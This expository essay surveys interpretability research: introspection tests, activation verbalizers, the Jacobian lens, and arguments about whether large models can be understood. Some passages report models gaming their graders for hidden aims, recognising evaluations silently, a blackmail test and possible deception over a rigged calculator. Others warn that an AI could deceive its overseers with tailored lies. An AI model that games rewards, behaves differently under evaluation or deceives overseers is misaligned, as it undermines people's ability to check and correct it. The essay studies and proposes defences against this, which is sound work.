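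Later replications were mixed. Ely Hahami and colleagues (2025) also got a 20% success rate with Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B, but the result was sensitive to changes in the task. The model was better at judging how strong the push was, choosing correctly among four levels up to 70% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald (2026) found that larger open models could often detect that something had changed without being able to identify it, so detecting a change and identifying it seem to be separate abilities. The models tended to guess common, concrete things such as an apple.

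A model's answer also depends on how the question is worded. In 2026, Theia Pearson-Vogel and colleagues studied a Qwen model with 32 billion weights. It almost always denied that anyone had planted a thought, although its middle layers contained a clear sign of one. When the researchers added an accurate explanation of how a model might detect a planted thought, the detection rate rose from under 1% to nearly 40%, with hardly any more false alarms. A model's denial is therefore weak evidence that it has no access to a state.

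### Turning activations into text and back

Researchers can also train a model to translate activations into words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that uses two modified copies of the model being studied. The first, the verbalizer, receives the activations for one token at one layer and writes a short text. The second, the reconstructor, predicts the activations from that text alone.

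The verbalizer can't read activations at first, so the researchers begin by training both copies on summaries. Claude Opus 4.5 reads passages and writes down what a language model would probably be tracking at the end of each. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to go the other way. After that nobody supplies any descriptions. The verbalizer writes several texts for each set of activations $h$, and training rewards those that give the reconstruction $\hat{h}$ a smaller error. The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained,

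$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average of the activations. A reconstructor that always produced the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The summaries alone gave scores of 0.3 to 0.4, and the later training raised them to between 0.6 and 0.8.

Since the reward depends only on reconstruction, the two copies could have developed a private code. The researchers checked for this by paraphrasing the texts, translating them into French and shuffling their points. The score fell only slightly each time, so most of the useful information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

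The method has helped explain why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. In one case, the verbalizer's texts mentioned Russian even before the user mentioned vodka, the only obvious cue. This suggested that Claude had learned to guess at a user's "real" native language. The team searched the training data and found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

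The researchers also used the method to check whether models recognize tests without writing that they do. They sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if the method's text for any of those tokens mentioned an evaluation. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 tests, and on seven of those ten, Claude had never written that it suspected a test. They also flagged two of 50 ordinary programming sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations. But on a test that tempts Claude to commit blackmail, the method found less awareness than Claude had expressed in writing, perhaps because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long reply.

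Many details in the verbalizer's texts are false. For example, the text it produced for a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more often true. Researchers can check these claims against the passage, but they can't check a claim about what Claude suspects in the same way.

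The score also means that the texts leave 20 to 40% of the variance unexplained at the one layer the verbalizer reads. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for every token it explains, so the researchers consider it impractical to explain every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) uses the Jacobian lens to find which words an internal state would tend to make a model write, immediately or later. The lens doesn't need a second model to write a description.

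They start by measuring how a tiny change to the activations at layer $\ell$ would change the final layer, both at the same token $t$ and at each later token $t'$. A table of such effects is called a Jacobian. They average these tables over a thousand varied texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Averaging removes effects specific to one context. Suppose a small push in some direction changes the score for "spider" by 0.4, 0.7 and 0.4 in three texts, and the score for "however" by 1.2, −0.9 and −0.3. The averages are 0.5 and 0, so the lens associates the direction with "spider".

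To read a new state, the researchers multiply its activations by $J_\ell$, then apply the model's usual last step, which turns activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary. This produces a ranked list of words. The lens also gives a direction for each token, and the J-space is the set of states that are sums of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a sentence about how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the spider direction for the ant direction, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, these swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time.

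The J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations, but it had a much larger share of the influence on what the model reported. The researchers split the representation of each concept into a part inside the J-space, typically 6 or 7% of the variance, and the rest. They then had the model think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and tried to change its answer by swapping either part for that of another item, scaled to the same strength. Swapping the part inside the J-space brought the new item into the model's top five answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% for the rest.

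The share of variance something accounts for is therefore a poor guide to its importance. The 20 to 40% of the variance that a natural language autoencoder fails to reconstruct could be mostly noise, or it could include something that determines the model's behaviour.

### What the model can't report

One experiment changed which language Claude said a passage was in without changing the language it used to continue the passage. Researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced the direction representing Spanish with the one representing French. Claude then said the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. Its ability to continue in Spanish therefore did not depend on the representation it used to name the language.

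Claude showed a similar split when writing text with lines of a fixed length. It broke the lines in about the right place, but no number appeared in the J-space unless the researchers asked for the length or for something that depended on it. Position similarly affected the shoppers' choices but not their explanations, but Claude could bring the number into the J-space when a question required it.

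Suppressing the whole J-space left Claude fluent and hardly affected its scores on multiple-choice questions, but at full strength the suppression reduced its score on two-step questions like the one about spiders to nearly zero. It did much less harm to arithmetic when Claude wrote out its working than when it answered directly. This is good evidence that Claude can do part of a calculation in its chain of thought, because it depended less on its internal working memory when it had written down the intermediate results.

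The lens can also show a conflict that doesn't appear in the text. The researchers started Claude's reply with the option it normally rejected, such as keeping food cheap rather than improving animal welfare, or the reverse. "BUT" then appeared prominently in the J-space, yet Claude went on to argue for that option in 88% of cases.

The lens also helps explain how Claude answers questions about planted thoughts. In one test, the researchers planted nothing but began Claude's reply with a claim to have detected a planted thought. The most likely next word was "elephant", and the lens showed that "elephant" was already present while Claude read the question. Adding the direction for lightning at that point made Claude name lightning instead, and this worked for most of the concepts they tried. Claude was therefore correctly reporting something in its activations, even though nobody had planted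 it. Because the researchers supplied the claim of detection, this version of the test shows that Claude can name such a state, but not that it would notice one on its own.

Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model and points out that the findings do not show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

Besides missing the other 90% of the variance, the lens produces little of use in the first third of the layers. It has directions only for single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It also can't show how words are related, so a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show whether Claude takes the spider to have eight legs. Some lists make no sense to the researchers. The lens can only produce words people already use, so it could not name a xeno-representation.

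### Who supplied the description?

A fluent description of a model's state may be accurate, accurate about only a small part of the state, or largely made up by the verbalizer that wrote it. A verbalizer is itself a large language model, so if it detects a recipe in some activations, it could add a plausible story about recipes that isn't in them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this the most worrying weakness of their method.

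In one of their best results, researchers studied a version of Claude trained to exploit quirks in its grader, for example by repeatedly recommending chocolate. The model had learned about these quirks from invented documents describing an Oxford study. The researchers gave AI agents a verbalizer, a model that describes another model's activations in text. The agents could then work out why the model behaved this way without searching its training data, and the verbalizer's texts sometimes even named the Oxford study. But the verbalizer started as a copy of the same model, so it had also learned from those documents. It may have found the study in the activations, or it may have recognized the situation and recalled the study from its own training.

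Some evidence favours the first explanation. Verbalizers that read a later layer described particular quirks but never mentioned the grader, which suggests that their descriptions depend on what the activations contain. The Jacobian lens has no translator that could add remembered facts. When Gurnee's team applied it to a model with the same hidden aim, "reward" and "bias" appeared among its top 25 words even when the question was 17 times 23. Neither word ever appeared for a model without that aim. Researchers could run the same control on the verbalizer by giving it activations from a model that had never seen the documents. If the verbalizer still named Oxford, the study would be coming from the verbalizer rather than the activations.

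Even an accurate word can suggest the wrong explanation. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 used a calculator that researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, and the verbalizer's text at that point referred to deception. The researchers concluded that Claude had registered the mismatch as it wrote its answer and had not planned to deceive anyone. The verbalizer's text for earlier tokens did not refer to deception, and an attribution graph showed that Claude had worked out 491 before it used the calculator and had relied more on that answer than on the calculator's.

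## Do size and complexity put a limit on understanding?

Even if a verbalizer never made anything up, a complete account of a large model might run to millions of pages, and nobody could take it in. Some writers think this problem has no solution and that advanced AI will always be partly beyond human understanding.

### Accurate or comprehensible

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a neural network that approves or rejects mortgages using a hundred facts about each applicant. An explanation that listed all hundred facts and every weight would just be a copy of the network, and nobody would learn much from it. People could follow an explanation that gave only the two most important facts, but it would be inaccurate because the other 98 also contributed. He concludes that for some decisions of an advanced AI, no explanation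 can be both comprehensible and completely accurate.

How much the other 98 facts matter depends on the applicant. Suppose the bank adds up points instead of using a network, and approves anyone who scores above zero. One woman's income adds 40 points, her debts subtract 25, and each of the other facts adds or subtracts at most 0.1. Those 98 facts can't subtract more than 9.8 points in total, so the bank would approve her whatever they were. "Her income outweighed her debts" leaves a lot out, but it correctly explains why she got the loan. If her debts had subtracted 35 points, the other facts could have changed the decision, and the same explanation might have been misleading. In a real network the facts also interact, so it is much harder to work out how much the omitted facts could matter.

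Yampolskiy supports his claim by comparing explanation to compressing a file without losing information. There are $2^N$ strings of $N$ binary digits, but only $2^N - 1$ shorter strings, so no method can shorten them all. Any one method can shorten fewer than one in 500 of them by ten or more digits.

The mathematics is correct, but it covers all possible strings, and most of those look like coin tosses. English text compresses easily because it is full of patterns, and a network trained on it may be too. The counting argument for xeno-representations had the same weakness. An explanation also doesn't have to preserve all the information.

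Nanda's modular addition network is a small counterexample, since the researchers replaced 433 of its neurons with short formulas without reducing its accuracy. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when a network groks, its internal complexity typically falls, as if it had replaced many memorized examples with something more compact. Training can therefore make a network easier to describe. But most of what a language model learns doesn't follow one neat rule, as modular addition does.

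Yampolskiy also argues that some accurate explanations would be too difficult for any human. Engineers could in principle turn a network into a giant list of "if" statements, and people could read each one. But 40 units that can each be on or off have about a trillion combinations, so nobody could understand the whole list. He says a superintelligence explaining itself to people would be like an adult telling a five-year-old that babies come from a seed and an egg, without mentioning DNA. He predicts that people couldn't understand concepts that require an IQ above 250, because nobody has ever scored that high.

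The IQ figure is a poor argument, because IQ ranks people against one another and doesn't measure how hard a concept is. The child is a better example, but even the simple story is partly true, since the child learns from it that a baby has two parents. Yampolskiy has also argued that a human mind, having a finite number of states, can't fully understand a mind with many more. But understanding a rule doesn't require a separate mental state for every case. Anyone who can carry digits understands how to add numbers of any length, even though there are infinitely many such sums.

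His conclusion is most convincing when "understand" means knowing everything that contributed to a decision. By that standard, nobody understands a car engine either, because nobody knows the exact shape of every scratch in its cylinders.

### Computations with no shortcut

The computer scientist Stephen Wolfram, in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), bases a similar argument on experiments with systems much simpler than neural networks. One was a row of cells in three colours. A cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours, so a complete rule has 27 entries. He wanted a rule whose pattern would grow from a single coloured cell and die out after exactly 40 steps. His program started with a rule that did nothing and changed one entry at a time at random, undoing any change that took the pattern further from the target.

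Repeating this produced many different rules that worked, but none used a clear procedure like one an engineer might design. In another experiment, the program chose between two rules at every position in a grid. Wolfram could make a pattern last the required 50 steps by putting the second rule in one well-chosen position. The search usually missed this simple solution and found complicated ones.

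He explains these results by computational irreducibility, the idea that some computations have no shortcut, so the only way to find the result is to carry out every step. He argues that training picks out computations like this because they happen to give the right answers. People can trace the steps, but they shouldn't expect a general account of why the steps work. He compares what training produces to a wall built from whatever stones were lying around. He thinks developers would lose much of what makes machine learning powerful if they insisted on computations that people can understand.

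Irreducibility is a better argument against prediction than against explanation. Deep Blue's designers couldn't predict its moves without running it, but they could explain every move afterwards. Wolfram also judges irreducibility mainly by how complicated his systems look, and doesn't prove that they have no simpler description. The networks that multiply modulo a prime also looked disordered until someone sorted the numbers by exponent.

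Wolfram's search also didn't favor simple rules over complicated ones that worked equally well. Nanda's team, by contrast, penalized large weights during training, and the tidy rotation procedure eventually replaced the memorized answers. Wolfram has shown that a search can succeed without finding a mechanism people would recognize, as Thompson's evolved circuit nearly did, but that doesn't mean neural networks usually succeed this way.

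### Gas laws and single molecules

Wolfram himself allows an important exception. Even irreducible systems contain what he calls pockets of reducibility, where a simple law holds. A gas is the standard example. A litre of air contains about 25 billion trillion molecules, each of which collides with others billions of times a second. Nobody could follow them all, but an engineer can use the ideal gas law:

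$$PV = nRT$$

Here $P$ is the pressure, $V$ the volume, $n$ the amount of gas, $T$ the temperature and $R$ a constant. If the engineer halves the volume and keeps the temperature the same, the pressure doubles. The law works because pressure is the combined effect of countless tiny impacts whose differences average out. It can't be used to predict where a particular molecule will be in a minute.

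Neither Yampolskiy nor Wolfram rules out useful summaries, though a summary that answers one question may be useless for another. Predicting how many mistakes a model will make in a million translations is like predicting the pressure of a gas, which depends on the average behavior of its molecules. Predicting whether any wording could get the model to help someone make a poison is more like predicting what a single molecule will do. Wolfram also raises the possibility that large-scale regularities in a network resemble the rhythms in brain waves, which are real but might reveal little about how the brain processes information.

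*What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) explains why comparing the brain to a gas may mislead neuroscientists. Gas atoms are all alike and soon lose all trace of their past, whereas each brain cell may be unique, with a memory that goes back to the animal's birth. A trained network is more like the brain. Swapping two atoms in a gas leaves its pressure unchanged, but swapping two groups of weights could leave a model unable to name the capital of Texas. People will therefore probably need many summaries of a network, each covering some of its parts, rather than one law for the whole.

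### Understanding the recipe

Lillicrap and Kording doubt that anyone can summarize a capable network well enough for the summary to replace it. They compare tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody knows a short list of rules for playing Go perfectly, and however many rules a player learns, the remaining ones still matter.

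They expect a system that deals with the everyday world to be even harder to compress, because the world is full of arbitrary facts, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns often hold them. At the time, researchers couldn't readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 numbers, and people couldn't read even the compressed versions.

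Lillicrap and Kording therefore suggest trying to understand a network through how people make it. Fewer than 100 lines of code can specify the architecture, objective and learning rule of a network that learns to recognize objects. Students can learn these in a course, and engineers can adapt them to new problems. The trained weights are much less useful to someone who wants to build something different.

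This is a real form of understanding, and today's developers have a lot of it, but it gives limited help to an auditor who has to decide whether a particular model is safe. Thompson knew his recipe completely and still had to investigate the circuit it produced.

Their argument about balloons is also weaker when applied to a summary of how a network uses its knowledge. Nobody can summarize an encyclopedia in a page, but "the articles are in alphabetical order" explains how to find any article. Similarly, a model's facts might be impossible to compress while its ways of retrieving and combining them are fairly simple. Claude's path from Dallas through Texas to Austin is an example. Lillicrap and Kording propose a much stricter test, which is to describe networks well enough to write a powerful one directly, without training it. No one can do this for a modern language model.

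### A physics of learning

Understanding the recipe could also mean being able to predict what it will produce. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, April 2026) argues that researchers are beginning to develop a theory that could make such predictions, which it calls learning mechanics. The theory would predict important statistics of the training process and of a network's internal representations, final weights and performance. It isn't expected to describe every weight, since a description that detailed would be as large as the network itself.

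Some of their evidence comes from scaling laws. Within one family of architectures, a network's loss on new data falls along a predictable curve as developers add computing power $C$:

$$L \approx a\,C^{-b}$$

If $b$ were 0.05, for example, ten times as much computing power would always reduce the loss by about 11%. Developers use these curves to decide how to use their computing power. But nobody knows why the loss follows them, and nobody can reliably calculate $b$ for a realistic network without measuring it.

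A better example of explanation concerns how the weights move during training. Imagine a loss shaped like a bowl, $L = \frac{s}{2}w^2$, where $s$ measures how sharply the sides curve. The slope is $sw$, so the usual training step gives

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta s w = (1 - \eta s)\,w$$

With $\eta = 0.1$ and $s = 15$, each step multiplies $w$ by −0.5, so the weight swings from side to side but settles at the bottom. With $s = 25$, each step multiplies it by −1.5, and the swings grow. The boundary is at $s = 2/\eta$, which here is 20.

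When researchers trained several kinds of network on CIFAR-10, the sharpest curvature rose to about $2/\eta$ and then stayed there. A fuller calculation shows that in a real network, the growing swings push the weights towards flatter ground, which reduces the curvature again. This is why training doesn't break down at this point, even though the bowl suggests it should. Later work predicted the path of the weights closely. The basic result applies to training that uses the whole dataset at every step, whereas developers train large models on small batches.

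Simon and colleagues also study what happens as a system becomes infinitely large, a strategy that worked for gases. As a network's layers get wider, its behaviour approaches one of two simpler patterns, depending on how the designer scales its output. In the "lazy" pattern, the network learns its task while its internal representations hardly change, while in the "rich" pattern it forms new features. Researchers saw the same contrast in a network with only 200 neurons. Related mathematics lets developers tune some settings on a small model and transfer them to a large one.

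Simon and colleagues acknowledge that theory still plays little role in everyday practice. They want learning mechanics to be the physics of deep learning, and mechanistic interpretability, which studies the mechanisms inside particular networks, to be its biology. A scaling law might predict the next model's average loss very accurately without showing which skills or goals produce it. Identifying those still requires a person or a machine to examine the network's internals.

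### Handing the work to machines

Someone who spent one minute on each of the 1.6 million neurons in Qwen3-32B would need about 13 working years, so researchers use AI to interpret AI. In the basic method, which OpenAI used on GPT-2 XL in 2023, a language model writes a short explanation of a neuron, then a model that sees only the explanation predicts the neuron's activity on other passages. If the predictions are poor, the first model can revise its explanation using the cases where they failed. An agent can also write its own test passages, change activations and decide what to examine next.

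OpenAI scored each explanation by the correlation between the real activity $a$ and the predicted activity $\hat{a}$:

$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(a, \hat{a})}{\sigma_a \, \sigma_{\hat{a}}}$$

A perfect explanation scores 1, and a useless one scores about 0. The 1.7% of neurons that passed had explanations scoring at least 0.7.

The process has since become much cheaper. In 2024, the non-profit EleutherAI asked a model only whether a passage would activate a feature, instead of how active the feature would be at every word. EleutherAI estimated that explaining and scoring 1.5 million features of GPT-2 this way would cost about $8,500 using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for the older method.

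Quality has been harder to improve. Jing Huang and colleagues (2023) examined the explanations in which GPT-4 was most confident and found many errors, with little or no sign that the neurons had the causal effects the explanations implied. A high score therefore can't replace an experiment on the network itself.

Agents can run such experiments. Sarah Schwettmann and colleagues (2023) tested agents on functions whose workings the researchers already knew. The agents did better than earlier automatic methods but failed to describe almost half of the functions accurately. In 2025, Anthropic gave an agent a version of Claude that, like the one that recommended chocolate, had been trained to exploit quirks in its grader. The agent found the hidden aim in 13% of its attempts. When another agent combined the findings of many separate investigations, the success rate rose to 42%.

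These figures come from older models, and AI agents have improved a great deal since. Cammarata has used modern AI tools to re-examine GPT-2 XL. But nobody knows in advance what hidden aim, if any, a new model has, so an agent that finds none may have missed one.

### When only a machine has the full explanation

Lillicrap and Kording mention that a superhuman AI might be able to understand a trained network that people never could. Mathematicians have faced a milder version of this problem. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any flat map, using a computer to check nearly 2,000 cases. No one could check all of them by hand, so some mathematicians felt they knew the theorem was true without knowing why. Georges Gonthier later verified the proof with a program that checks each logical step. People can trust his result because they understand the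 few rules the program applies, even though they can't take in the whole proof.

People could similarly have good reason to trust an AI's report that a model was safe without understanding how the model worked. They would be in a better position if the AI could also answer specific questions in terms they could follow and check. They would then be like a historian who has an archive too large to read but can use a reliable index to find any document that matters.

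Yampolskiy warns that an explanation made for another AI might be in a form only that AI can use, and that an advanced AI could tell people convincing lies tailored to what it knows about human behaviour. People would therefore have to test its explanations without relying on its honesty.

People who use an AI to explain another model could test it by having it commit to an explanation, then choosing interventions on the model and requiring the AI to predict their effects. They could also mix in networks whose mechanisms they already know, without telling the AI which these are, and networks with random weights, for which any elaborate explanation should fail. A second AI could examine the same model separately, although two systems that learned from much the same text might make the same mistakes. The strongest check would be a formal proof that a simple program could verify, but compact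 proofs have so far worked only for toy networks.

Spot checks are good at catching common errors. If 1% of an AI's claims are false, checking 300 chosen at random has a 95% chance of exposing at least one. If only one claim in a million is false, the chance is about 0.03%. An AI that lied about a single dangerous mechanism would probably pass such a check, so people should focus their checks on the claims that matter most.

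### Impossible or just slow?

Horvitz and West warned in 2026 that AI capability is growing faster than people's understanding of it. Barez and colleagues make a similar assessment in their November review. They argue that behavioural tests and safety training are not robust against a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims. But they also think it's unclear whether current mechanistic methods can deal with such failures, and they count false confidence from partial or mistaken explanations among the field's risks.

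Even if Hilton is right that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, they could eventually understand far more. A thousand people could spend a minute on every neuron in Qwen3-32B in less than a week. Examining every pair of neurons the same way would take them more than 10,000 years, but faster AI might shorten this, and a better theory might show which pairs are worth examining. Companies release new models every few months, though, so researchers could fall further behind even if they could understand each model eventually.

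A limit in principle would remain however much time and help people had. It could arise because no description that answers the question is short enough for a person to understand, or because people can't form the necessary concept, as McGinn believed about consciousness. The first possibility is easier to investigate. Researchers could measure how well explanations of increasing length predict one kind of behaviour. If a ten-page explanation predicted 90% of cases and a hundred-page one predicted 99.9%, more work would largely solve the problem. If every tenfold increase in length added only a little, the behaviour would be more like Go, where the rules a player hasn't learned always matter. The same model could give the first result for arithmetic and the second for questions about balloons.
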